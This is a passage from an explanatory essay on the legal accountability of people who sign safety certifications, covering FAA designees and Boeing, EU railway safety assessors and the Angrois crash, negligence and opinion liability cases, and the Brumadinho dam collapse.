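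By then the FAA had changed the procedure. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that a September 2023 policy revision introduced a review process for terminations. Lasky, Puglia and Matlach, two former pilot examiners and a former DER, are now challenging the new procedure in a Florida class action. Their *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the FAA replaced the right to appeal with only an "ability to respond". They say the FAA has ended designations based on anonymous complaints whose details it withheld, and sometimes on information it had been told was false. They say it then publishes the words "for cause", which damages the designee's reputation and closes off other aviation jobs. They argue that this violates their constitutional right to due process, and they want damages, reinstatement and the right to appeal restored.

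Designees would struggle to claim a property right in an appointment that the statute lets the government end for any reason. The argument about reputation looks stronger, because the FAA could end a designation without publicly implying that the designee did something wrong.

The plaintiffs also allege that fear of complaints discourages examiners from failing pilots, and that this has made flying less safe. They give no failure rates to support this and have a financial interest in the outcome, but the mechanism is plausible. If a candidate who fails can endanger the examiner's livelihood with an anonymous complaint, and one who passes has no reason to complain, examiners can protect themselves by passing people. Penalties can then make a signer more lenient instead of more careful.

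### Pressure at Boeing

The FAA forbids anyone from pressuring a designated engineering representative (DER) to approve data that the DER finds non-compliant or has not had time to review. DERs must report coercion, and their employers must give them enough independence to be objective. Members of Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) units face the same conflict of interest, and their managers may have a delivery date to meet.

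Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety Oversight* describes a 2016 Boeing survey of 523 employees who handled safety certification. Nearly 40 percent perceived "potential undue pressure" from managers. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often employees gave in.

In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $1.25 million over managers' conduct at its South Carolina factory and the way the company had organised its ODA unit. It alleged that at least four managers, including the factory's vice president of 787 operations and its director of jet deliveries, had pressured or interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. According to the FAA, managers pushed unit members to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. It also alleged that Boeing had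 refused to interview a manager in the unit for a promotion because that manager had reported undue pressure.

Boeing settled in February 2021. The FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022) set the payment at $1,217,854, $33,333 less than the original proposal. The FAA had dropped the penalty for the alleged retaliation after reviewing "the adequacy of the evidence". Retaliation of this kind is difficult to prove because a refused interview can have many explanations, and a unit member considering whether to report a manager may know that.

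The FAA (2021) also collected $5.4 million in deferred penalties because Boeing had missed targets in a 2015 settlement and some managers had not given enough priority to following the rules. Boeing had paid $12 million when it entered that settlement, and had already formally promised to improve when the pressure in South Carolina occurred.

Also in February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general published a review of how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The inspector general found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that unit members were adequately independent. The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, until after the first crash. Greater independence alone would not have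 solved this second problem, because the FAA had delegated work without knowing enough about the system to see where the risk lay.

Congress had already responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Its main safeguards for unit members were these:

- The FAA must approve each new unit member, whom the company had previously been able to appoint itself.
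- Companies may not stop unit members from talking directly to the FAA.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member breaks the law and can personally face a civil fine.
- Interference includes giving unit members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA, as well as harassing or threatening them.

The last of these covers the ways a company can compromise a signer without openly intimidating them. An engineer who has to help meet a production target and also decide whether the product complies is under pressure even if their manager is considerate.

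Pressure on ODA unit members continued. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed $3,139,319 in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. During that period a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA cited hundreds of quality failures at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at a supplier. It also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the member eventually signed.

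Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026. The aviation journalist Matt Ryan writes in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that the payment became public only when Reuters reported it later that year. The fine was the largest the law allowed, but it equaled roughly 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue of about $66.5 billion. Pressure on a signer was only one of several violations the fine covered. FLYING magazine reported that the FAA has since given Boeing back full responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates, the documents that clear individual aircraft to fly.

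### The trial of Mark Forkner

Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, who had been its chief technical pilot at Boeing. His job had included dealing with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need for the new aircraft, and he was tried for what he had told that group, not for a sign-off.

MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The October 2021 indictment alleged that Forkner learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA group had been told, and that he hid this. The group left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and Boeing's manuals for pilots did not explain it. Prosecutors argued that his concealment defrauded the airlines that bought the aircraft. Boeing had already agreed to a settlement of more than $2.5 billion, in which it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived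 the FAA.

Forkner's lawyers answered that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed of changes to MCAS. The judge dismissed two of the six charges before the trial. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours.

The verdict leaves open whether a careless signer can be punished. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had schemed to defraud customers, which is much harder than showing the kind of negligence for which Gillum and Duncan lost their licences.

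The case shows how hard it is to single out one person when knowledge is spread across a company. Some engineers knew how MCAS worked, others assessed its hazards, and Forkner discussed training with the regulator. A defendant in that position can plausibly say that the others failed to tell him something, and jurors may wonder why only he was charged. If one named engineer had been required to certify that the FAA's training group had an accurate and complete description of MCAS, investigators would at least have had a definite statement to test. That engineer would also have had a reason to ask the people who had changed the software.

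### When the signer and the applicant share an employer

The arrangement has advantages. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than an outside inspector could, and the FAA could not quickly replace them. Managers also could not simply ignore a unit member's objection, because they needed that member's sign-off. In the case behind the 2025 fine, the unit member correctly concluded that the aircraft did not comply, and the resulting pressure was a violation that the FAA could punish without waiting for an accident. Boeing said the 2020 allegations had been reported internally, investigated and disclosed to the FAA, so the reporting channels worked at least some of the time.

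But the FAA's cases include only the pressure that came to light. If a unit member gives in and doesn't report it, the signed form looks the same as one signed in good faith. The 2016 survey suggests that pressure was far more common than two enforcement cases would imply.

The signature did much less to protect the signer's independence. The managers in South Carolina could threaten to replace unit members because the company controlled their jobs, and refusing to sign is harder when the person asking also influences your next promotion. The penalties didn't correct this imbalance, because a unit member who refused risked a career, while the announced fines fell on Boeing and were small compared with the cost of delaying deliveries. Since 2020 the law has allowed the FAA to fine an interfering supervisor personally. The 2025 case was an obvious occasion to use that power, but the FAA again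 announced fines against the company.

Making the unit members more liable would not help much. They already had reasons to be careful, and the member in the 2025 case had correctly found the aircraft non-compliant before the pressure began. That person lacked protection from colleagues who wanted a different answer. Evaluators stationed inside AI developers, as some 2026 bills propose, would need the same protection if the developer could influence their pay or their next job.

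Using consultant DERs solves only part of the problem. A consultant has no promotion to lose, but the applicant still chooses and pays them, and can hire someone more agreeable next time. The Miami bridge reviewer also worked for a separate firm, but left out the analysis that the firm's client would not pay for.

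## Independent assessors of railway safety

European railways usually choose the assessors who check their safety work, much as American aircraft makers choose consultant DERs. Unlike a DER, whose signature is an approval, a railway assessor gives only an opinion. The railway itself declares that the risks are under control, and it may do so even if the assessor disagrees.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out this procedure, which has applied since May 2015 to technical, operational and organisational changes on EU railways. The *proposer* is whoever wants to make the change, typically a train operator, a manufacturer or the *infrastructure manager*, the company that runs the tracks. The *assessment body* independently reviews how the proposer assessed the change. It can be an organisation, a single expert, or a department of the proposer's own company if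 it is independent enough.

### From hazard list to declaration

Suppose a railway wants to replace the staff at a level crossing with automatic barriers and a radar that detects cars stuck on the track. (This example is invented.)

The railway first decides whether the change is *significant*. Unless a national rule settles the question, it uses expert judgement to weigh six things:

- the worst credible result of a failure;
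- how new the change is;
- how complex it is;
- how hard it would be to monitor afterwards;
- how hard it would be to reverse;
- what it adds to other recent changes that each seemed minor.

If the railway decides that a change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the decision, and no assessor needs to see the project. The level crossing is clearly significant, because a failure could leave a car in front of a train. In doubtful cases, the railway decides whether it needs an assessment, and it would have to pay for one.

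Next, the railway defines the system and enters every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a *hazard record*. One entry might be "barriers stay up as a train approaches". The railway must then show, in one of three ways, that each risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, which might cover the barrier motors. It can compare the system with a similar one already proven safe in similar conditions, such as the same barriers on a neighbouring line. If neither method covers a hazard, as might be true of the radar, it must estimate the risk explicitly. The assessor is not allowed to dictate which method the railway uses.

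When a railway estimates risk explicitly and a technical failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the railway need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure will happen at most once in a billion operating hours. Even a thousand control units running day and night would take about 114 years to operate for that long in total, far longer than any trial. The railway must therefore also show that good safety and quality processes controlled mistakes in design and manufacture, and somebody has to judge whether those processes were good enough.

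The assessment body should join at the earliest appropriate stage. It studies the change, examines the processes for managing safety and quality, and checks whether people followed them. It then gives the railway a safety assessment report. Finally, the railway declares in writing that "all identified hazards and associated risks are controlled to an acceptable level".

Under the regulation, "the risk assessment process shall fall within the responsibility of the proposer", but national law governs civil liability. The assessment body is responsible for evaluating whether the proposer applied the process correctly. If level-crossing barriers later fail to come down, the railway has to explain why it declared the risk acceptable, and the assessor why it considered the railway's work sound.

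The regulation does not require a named individual to sign either document. The report must identify the assessment body, and the declaration comes from the proposer, which is normally a company. In practice somebody signs for each organisation, but the regulation attaches no personal penalty to that signature.

### Inside the assessor's report

The regulation lists the minimum contents of a safety assessment report. A report on the level crossing might fill them in like this:

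| Required content | Level-crossing example |
|---|---|
| Identity of the assessment body | The firm's name and accreditation |
| Assessment plan | Read the documents, interview the designers and watch the tests |
| Scope and limitations | Covers the barriers, radar and control software, but not the road layout |
| Work done | Traced 15 of the 60 recorded hazards through to the test results |
| Breaches of the regulation, and recommendations | The railway has not shown that the radar detects cars in heavy snow; it should keep staff at the crossing in snow until it has tested this |
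| Conclusions | "On the evidence examined, and subject to the recommendation about snow, the risk management process and its results are suitable." |

The European Commission does not prescribe wording for the conclusion. The conclusion in the table is an opinion, limited to the evidence the assessor saw and dependent on a condition. "We found no evidence that the crossing is unsafe" would be much weaker, because an assessor could truthfully say it after looking at almost nothing.

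The conclusion does not mention that the assessor left 45 hazards untraced. The certification letters for the Miami footbridge had a similar omission, but the railway assessor must state the limits of the work somewhere in the report, so a careful reader can find them.

The snow condition is useful only if somebody carries it out. The hazard record must name who controls each hazard, and whoever operates the crossing must keep the record up to date after it opens. A manager who wants to remove the staff three winters later should therefore be able to see from the record why they are there.

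### When the railway disagrees

If the railway thinks the snow finding is excessive because the crossing is in a mild valley, it can reject the finding and open the crossing without staff. The regulation lets the proposer, here the railway, decide "if and how to take into account" the assessor's conclusions. The railway must justify and document any disagreement, but it does not need the assessor's consent.

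Other bodies have limited power to intervene. When a new subsystem or vehicle needs authorisation, the regulation requires the national safety authority to accept the proposer's declaration. The authority can demand more checks or risk analyses only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, which may be hard to do without the extra analysis. Another assessment body must not question an earlier report on the same system if the conditions of use are the same and equivalent criteria for acceptable risk apply. This spares manufacturers from proving the same thing in every country, but one assessor's mistake can carry over into later assessments.

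A railway assessor therefore has less power than a Boeing unit member, who could hold up an aircraft by refusing to sign. The written disagreement may still persuade managers to test the radar, because few would want to have put in writing why the railway ignored a specific warning. Investigators would find that document if a car were hit in a snowstorm.

It makes sense to leave the decision with the railway because it controls the budget, the staff and the maintenance, while the assessor sees the project only through documents and visits. An assessor with a veto would probably face more pressure to approve, and the railway's managers might start to treat safety as the assessor's job.

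### Accreditation, insurance and British practice

An assessment body normally needs accreditation or official recognition. It has to know the standard techniques of safety analysis, the parts of the railway affected by the change, and how to audit management systems. It must also satisfy ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies that covers competence, impartiality and independence. Recognition by a member state lasts at most five years. The recognising body must check periodically that the assessor still qualifies, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw recognition if the assessor no longer does.

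The regulation does not mention insurance, but it adopts the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, which requires inspection bodies to make adequate provision for liabilities arising from their work, for example through insurance or financial reserves. The standard sets no minimum sum, so an assessor could meet this requirement and still be unable to compensate the victims of a major accident, especially if a policy exclusion applied.

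Britain kept the regulation in domestic law after leaving the EU. British rail and defence projects had already been using *independent safety assessors* for years. Under British guidance, these assessors judge whether the safety requirements suit the intended use and whether the system meets them. The EU definition of an assessment body mentions only whether the system meets its requirements, though the body must also be competent to judge whether a risk assessment is complete. In practice, one firm can often act as both independent safety assessor and assessment body.

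The assessor's contract largely determines its liability to the client, and consultancy contracts commonly cap that liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a British business cannot limit by contract its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. The cap therefore mainly limits claims for financial losses, such as the cost of closing and rebuilding a crossing.

### The derailment at Angrois

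On 24 July 2013 a high-speed train derailed on the Angrois curve, just outside Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain. It hit a concrete wall and caught fire, according to Reuters' *Train driver, safety official convicted over Spain's worst train crash in decades*. The trial court counted 79 deaths and 143 injuries, though some reports put the death toll at 80. The speed limit on the curve was 80 km/h, and reports of the train's speed range from 179 to 220 km/h. The driver, Francisco Garzón, had been on the phone to the train's guard, who wanted to arrange a change of track at a later station.

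Spain's high-speed lines used two systems to protect trains. The European system, ERTMS, automatically brakes a train that goes too fast. The older Spanish system, ASFA, relied on the driver to slow down for a curve like this one.

Crónica Económica reports that the contractors who designed the line's protection listed derailment as a hazard in their preliminary analysis, and ERTMS as the measure that would control it. They warned that ASFA alone would not cover the risk. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* explains that the track at the curve nevertheless had no equipment to check a train's speed automatically. Adif, the state-owned infrastructure manager, made no risk assessment of its own.

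A further decision removed protection on board the train. *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026) describes how faults in the ERTMS equipment on this type of train were causing unplanned stops and delays on the new line. In June 2012 the train operator, Renfe, switched the equipment off with Adif's permission. The permission was initially for a month, but the equipment was still off when the train crashed more than a year later.

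Investigating judges named several dozen Adif managers and technicians as suspects over the years. Only Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former director of traffic safety, went to trial. Two victims' groups accused both men of 80 homicides and 145 injuries through serious professional negligence and asked for four years in prison for each, according to Metropolitano.

Cortabitarte told the court in October 2022 that evaluating the track's risks had not been his job, and he blamed the driver, according to Spain in English. The public prosecutors began the trial seeking the same punishment for both men. Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026) reports that the prosecutors changed their minds at the last moment and supported Cortabitarte's acquittal, as the state's lawyers did.

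In July 2024 Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both men of 79 counts of homicide and 143 of causing injury through gross negligence. She sentenced each to two and a half years in prison and a four-and-a-half-year ban from his profession. In her view, Cortabitarte had a legal and contractual duty to ensure the line was safe to operate, and the contractors' analysis had already identified the risk of derailment.

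### The acquittal

On 23 January 2026 the Provincial Court of A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one and upheld Garzón's sentence. The majority left the trial judge's findings of fact unchanged (Reinero, 2026, *Trece años después de Angrois, el caso sigue pendiente del Constitucional*) but disagreed with her about what those facts proved. Bustos summarises the majority's reasons.

The court first found that no Spanish or EU rule in force in 2011 required a further risk study. Adif had followed the usual procedure, and the standards of the time allowed it to rely on the driver. Ara's *The former head of traffic safety at Adif has been acquitted* likewise reports that the court thought he had followed the established standards for commissioning new lines. In *T.J. Hooper*, American judges were willing to find an industry's custom inadequate, but that was a civil case in which nobody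 faced prison.

The majority also doubted that the missing study had caused the deaths. Spanish criminal law required near-certainty that a study would have led Adif to install or restore automatic protection, and that this would have prevented the crash. Several experts supported the second point. Specialists from Cedex, a public engineering research centre, testified that ERTMS would have stopped the train in time and that disconnecting it had increased the risk a millionfold. The first point was harder to prove because it depended on what Adif's managers would have done with a study nobody wrote. The contractors' warning shows that Adif could have known about the danger, but it also suggests that another document might have made no difference.

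Finally, the majority tried to judge the decisions by what people knew in 2011, without the benefit of hindsight.

The third judge, Marta Canales Gantes, dissented. She thought European technical standards had required a risk evaluation before the line opened, and that leaving it out had put the whole burden on the driver. She also noted that Cortabitarte had signed the line's safety certificate on 7 December 2011 without verifying that the line complied, and had later authorised the disconnection of ERTMS.

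The ruling could not be appealed to the Supreme Court because the case predated the reform that allowed such appeals. Garzón and the victims instead applied to the Constitutional Court, which reviews whether the proceedings respected their rights. Those applications were still pending in July 2026. Garzón also asked the government for a pardon. That September, prosecutors supported a partial pardon, citing his lung disease, his care for his disabled mother and the time that had passed (elDiario.es, *Fiscalía se muestra a favor de un indulto parcial al maquinista*, 2026). A judge also supported it (RTVE, *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia*, 2026). On 15 October, a judge suspended his entry to prison until the government decides on the pardon (González, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026).

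### The signer, the decision-maker and the driver

The court therefore convicted only the driver. Cortabitarte had both signed the safety certificate and authorised the disconnection, but the court did not convict him for either act. Renfe had asked for the disconnection, and other people had designed and approved the line's protection, but none of them stood trial.

Garzón was the easiest to convict because his mistake came seconds before the crash and plainly caused it. Cortabitarte had signed more than nineteen months earlier, and many people's decisions came between his signature and the deaths. According to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026), several judges had complained that the "complexity" and "fragmentation" of Adif's organisation and of the railway rules made it hard to establish who was responsible. If a company divides safety work among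 enough people, each can say that the missing check was somebody else's job.

Cortabitarte's signature might have counted for more before a licensing board. The Spanish prosecution had to prove both his duty and a causal link to a criminal standard. In the Hyatt case, Missouri's board did not have to prove causation, and the statute specified what a seal covered. A board applying Missouri's approach could have asked only whether Cortabitarte had checked what he certified, which he had not done if the dissenting judge was right.

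The Commission adopted Regulation 402/2013 less than three months before the crash, and it took effect two years later, too late for this case. Today, a railway that wanted to switch off automatic braking would have to decide whether the change was significant. It would struggle to deny that it was, since the worst credible result is a derailment at high speed. It might argue that ASFA had a long safety record, but a comparison with existing lines is valid only if operating conditions are similar, and few lines require a driver to brake from 200 km/h to 80 km/h with no automatic system to correct a mistake. An assessor who traced the derailment hazard through the record would find that the measure meant to control it was missing.

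The regulation would also make it easier to trace responsibility. The proposer must write down each participant's tasks at the start and describe the experts who carried out the risk assessment. These requirements would weaken the defence that no rule required a study. But the proposer, which would be Adif or Renfe, must do the study, and prosecutors would still have to show which individual had failed to do their job.

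## How liability reaches a signer and what limits it

The Spanish prosecutors in the Angrois case needed near-certainty that a missing study had caused deaths. A client, an injured stranger or a licensing board can pursue a signer on weaker proof. Each uses a separate legal route, and one bad sign-off can expose the signer to all of them at once.

| Route | Who can start it | What they must prove | What the signer can lose |
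|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The client | A broken promise, usually to use reasonable skill and care, and a resulting loss | Money, often up to an agreed cap, and usually the firm's |
| Negligence | Anyone the signer owed a duty of care | A duty, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused | Money, with no agreed cap |
| Discipline | A licensing board, often after a complaint | A breach of professional duty, even if nobody was hurt | The licence, and sometimes a fine |
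| Criminal law | A prosecutor | Every element of the crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty, a career, a fine |

### The client's claim

A client who hires an engineering firm has a contract with the firm. The employee who signs the drawings is usually not a party to that contract, so the client can sue only the firm for breach of contract, and any liability cap they agreed on limits the damages.

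Some clients avoid the cap by suing the individual for negligence. A Florida golf club did this in *Witt v. La Gorce Country Club* (2010), after a geologist's advice on a water treatment system went wrong. The club had agreed to limit what it could recover from the geologist's firm, but the appeal court held that the geologist personally owed the club a professional duty, which the limit did not cover.

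In 2013, Florida's legislature allowed a firm's contract to shield its individual engineers and geologists from personal liability for economic loss, if the contract says so prominently and the firm carries the insurance that the contract requires. Someone who is physically injured can still sue the signer.

### Strangers who relied on the certificate

A person who has no contract with the signer cannot sue for breach of contract, so the first question in a negligence claim is whether the signer owed that person a duty of care. The leading cases mostly concern accountants and banks, because their certificates circulate most widely.

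In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 signed copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the company was insolvent, and someone there had invented many of the customer debts it listed. Touche knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders but didn't know which lenders. One of them, Ultramares, relied on a copy and lost its money when Stern went bankrupt.

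New York's highest court refused to let Ultramares recover for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The damages could far exceed the fee. Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo had allowed a buyer of beans to recover from a public weigher who overstated their weight. The weigher had sent the buyer a copy of the certificate and knew which sale it was for, so the possible loss had a limit.

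*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) still allowed strangers to sue for fraud. The court ordered a new trial on that claim because the accountants had certified as a fact, from their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. A jury could find that they had no such knowledge, and could treat extreme carelessness as evidence that they never really believed their own opinion. A signer who certifies without checking can therefore be liable to many more people than one who checks and makes a mistake.

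English law reached a similar result in a different way. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a customer, Easipower, could pay its bills. Easipower's bank gave a favourable reference, free of charge and "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that someone who gives advice can owe a duty to a person they have no contract with, if they take on responsibility for the advice and the other person reasonably relies on it. The bank still won, because its disclaimer showed that it had taken on no responsibility.

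The same court narrowed the duty in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo took over an electronics company, Fidelity, after reading audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million, and later alleged that Fidelity had made a loss. The judges asked whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The auditors could easily foresee that investors would read published accounts, but a duty also required them to know that their statement would reach Caparo, or a group to which it belonged, in connection with a particular kind of transaction. The law requires audits so that shareholders can supervise the directors, whereas Caparo had used this one to decide what to buy.

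Caparo, Ultramares and the advertising agency all lost money on deals. The loss of cargo when a ship sinks is closer to the harm a safety certificate is supposed to prevent.

In February 1986 a cargo ship, the *Nicholas H*, anchored off Puerto Rico with cracks in its hull. A surveyor came from its *classification society*, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition. He first wanted permanent repairs, but accepted temporary welding after the shipowners resisted. The ship sailed and sank about a week later. The law capped the shipowners' liability according to the ship's tonnage. The cargo owners recovered $500,000 from them and sued the society for the remaining $5.7 million.

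In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but held by four votes to one that the classification society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn reasoned that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who had insured themselves accordingly. Letting cargo owners sue the society would upset that division and add another layer of insurance, which shipowners would end up paying for. He also worried that societies working for the collective good would become defensive and avoid risky inspections where ships most needed them. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought this was an ordinary case of physical damage because the surveyor had let a cracked ship sail with other people's goods aboard.

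Lord Steyn's argument depends heavily on the cargo owners being insured businesses with a contract to protect. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to extend it to an injured passenger. An inspector had certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly although its propeller did not suit its gearbox, and it crashed on a test flight. The passenger could sue both the inspector and the association that ran the certification scheme. Passengers do not negotiate over who bears the risk of a bad inspection, and the inspection existed to protect them.

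A pedestrian under a falling footbridge is in the same position as the passenger. Cardozo's fear of open-ended liability also has less force there, because a bridge can hold only a limited number of people. For a system with many millions of users, though, the possible claims would again have no obvious limit.

### When an honest opinion misleads

A signer who owes a duty may argue that the certificate was only an honestly held opinion. The fullest treatment of that defence is the US Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* ruling, which concerned shares.

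Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public in 2005, it told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that payments it received from drug makers were illegal kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable for untrue or misleading statements in share offering documents, even if nobody meant to deceive.

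Justice Elena Kagan's opinion separated two questions. The first was whether Omnicare had stated something untrue. A sincere statement of opinion is not untrue just because the opinion turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion can be untrue if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if the statement contains a false fact. For example, a company might say, "I believe our televisions have the sharpest picture because we use a technology our competitors lack", when its competitors have the technology too.

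The second question was whether Omnicare had left out something that made a sincere opinion misleading. People who read an expert opinion assume that it has a suitable basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors expect it to have consulted a lawyer, and the statement misleads them if the company did not or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But the company need not disclose every doubt. A reasonable investor knows that forming an opinion often means weighing conflicting evidence, and would not feel deceived to learn that one junior lawyer had disagreed with six senior ones. The court also told judges to read the opinion together with any caveats around it, and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

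The ruling suggests that a safety opinion can mislead even when its signer believes it. For example, a checker who writes, "In our opinion the bridge is safe for public use," may mislead the highway authority if she never analysed the joints, or if she knows that a colleague's model showed them failing. A small disagreement over wind loads that she considered and rejected would not make her opinion misleading. The letters about the Miami bridge look much worse by this test than by one that asks only whether the reviewer believed them.

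As law, *Omnicare* is narrower, because it interprets a statute that protects buyers of securities. The statute covers named experts and lists engineers alongside accountants, so an engineer who lets a mining company quote her safety opinion in a share offering could be directly liable under it. Kagan drew on a similar idea in ordinary American misrepresentation law. But people hurt in a bridge collapse have usually never read the bridge's certificate, so it did not mislead them. They would need to argue that it misled the authority into letting them onto the bridge.

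The test also depends on readers sharing some idea of what an expert normally does before giving an opinion. Engineers know what a bridge check includes, but a new field may have no such shared standard, so the signer would be wise to write down what she did and what she skipped.

### Boards and prosecutors

Disciplinary boards can ignore most of this, as the Hyatt Regency engineers discovered, because they need not show a duty to any particular victim.

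The fault that prosecutors must show depends on the charge. The Spanish trial over the Angrois train crash concerned serious carelessness. Prosecutors in Brazil have brought a more serious charge, intentional homicide, against engineers who declared a dam stable. In Brazilian law, intentional homicide can include knowingly accepting the risk of killing someone.

### The Brumadinho dam

The dam stood above the Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, in the state of Minas Gerais, and held back *tailings*, the wet waste from processing iron ore. Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, owned it. The dam collapsed around half past twelve on 25 January 2019, and the mud buried the mine's offices and canteen. The collapse killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn babies, as the families do. Most of the dead were working at the mine.

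Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had declared the dam stable. The dam's operator needed such a declaration to satisfy the mining regulator.

The dispute is about the *factor of safety*, which is the strength holding a slope up divided by the forces pulling it down. At 1.0 the slope is on the point of failing. The danger at Brumadinho was *liquefaction*, in which wet tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, but a panel of experts that Vale had convened recommended at least 1.3.

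Investigators later obtained an email that one of the engineers, Makoto Namba, had sent to colleagues in May 2018, while the analysis was under way. He expected the dam's factor of safety to fall below 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not then sign the declaration, and the whole mine would have to stop at once. He also predicted that Vale would press them on whether they were going to sign. After the collapse, he told police that a Vale manager had asked him almost exactly that, and that he had felt pressure because his firm might lose the contract. TÜV SÜD signed the declaration in June and again in September.

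Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)* summarises a complaint to German prosecutors, which alleges that TÜV SÜD's staff saw that the dam fell short of the required standard and switched to a new, faulty method of calculation instead of refusing to sign. State prosecutors in Brazil, quoted by the federal government's legal office (AGU, 2022), similarly alleged that employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD had conspired to falsify the stability reports, and that Vale and its consultants had known of the dam's critical condition for more than a year.

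TÜV SÜD denies any legal responsibility. *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years* (Gilberto Costa, 2026) reports the company's position that the declarations were legitimate and met the law and technical standards of the time, and that the dam was stable when its engineers signed. The company has a real argument about the standards, since the Brazilian regulator made 1.3 a binding minimum for this kind of analysis only after the disaster. But Namba's email weakens that argument. An engineer may depart from a recommended figure for good reasons, but Namba had apparently treated 1.3 as the condition for signing before he knew the result. A regulator who received the declaration would also have wanted to know that the margin was 9 percent. In *Omnicare*'s terms, this is much closer to ignoring the lawyers' contrary advice than to leaving out one junior colleague's doubts.

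Criminal proceedings against the signers came first and are still going on. Four days after the collapse, police arrested Namba, his colleague André Jum Yassuda and three Vale employees. ((o))eco's *STJ manda soltar engenheiros que atestaram segurança de Brumadinho* lists the suspected offences as environmental crime, making false statements in documents and aggravated homicide. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), one of Brazil's highest courts, soon ordered the release of all five.

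State prosecutors charged 16 people in 2020, but Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) annulled the case in 2021 because it belonged in the federal courts. The dispute over jurisdiction then went to the Supreme Court, which settled it only in December 2022, according to The Brazilian Report. The case restarted in January 2023, four years after the deaths.

Hearings opened on 23 February 2026. TRF6 (2026), the federal regional court in Minas Gerais, lists Vale and TÜV SÜD themselves among the defendants, on homicide and environmental charges. Fifteen people faced trial then, four of them from TÜV SÜD. The number rose to sixteen in April, when the STJ restored the charges against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, as reported in Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). In June three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale asked the STJ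 to end the prosecution against them, but the judges unanimously refused (Carneiro, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*, 2026). The hearings, with more than 160 witnesses, should run until May 2027, and the judge will then decide whether to send the case to a jury.

Nobody has yet been convicted, but Brazilian courts can still convict years after a collapse. *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (Fonseca, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an appeals court convicted the mining company Samarco and three former managers over the collapse of another dam, which had killed 19 people almost eleven years earlier. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation of TÜV SÜD by early 2027.

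The main civil case against the certifier is also in Munich. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, reports that more than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million in total. The parents, children and partners of the dead each seek around €680,000. German judges are hearing the case under Brazilian law, which imposes strict liability for environmental damage and extends it to indirect polluters. If a certifier counts as an indirect polluter, the claimants may not have to prove negligence.

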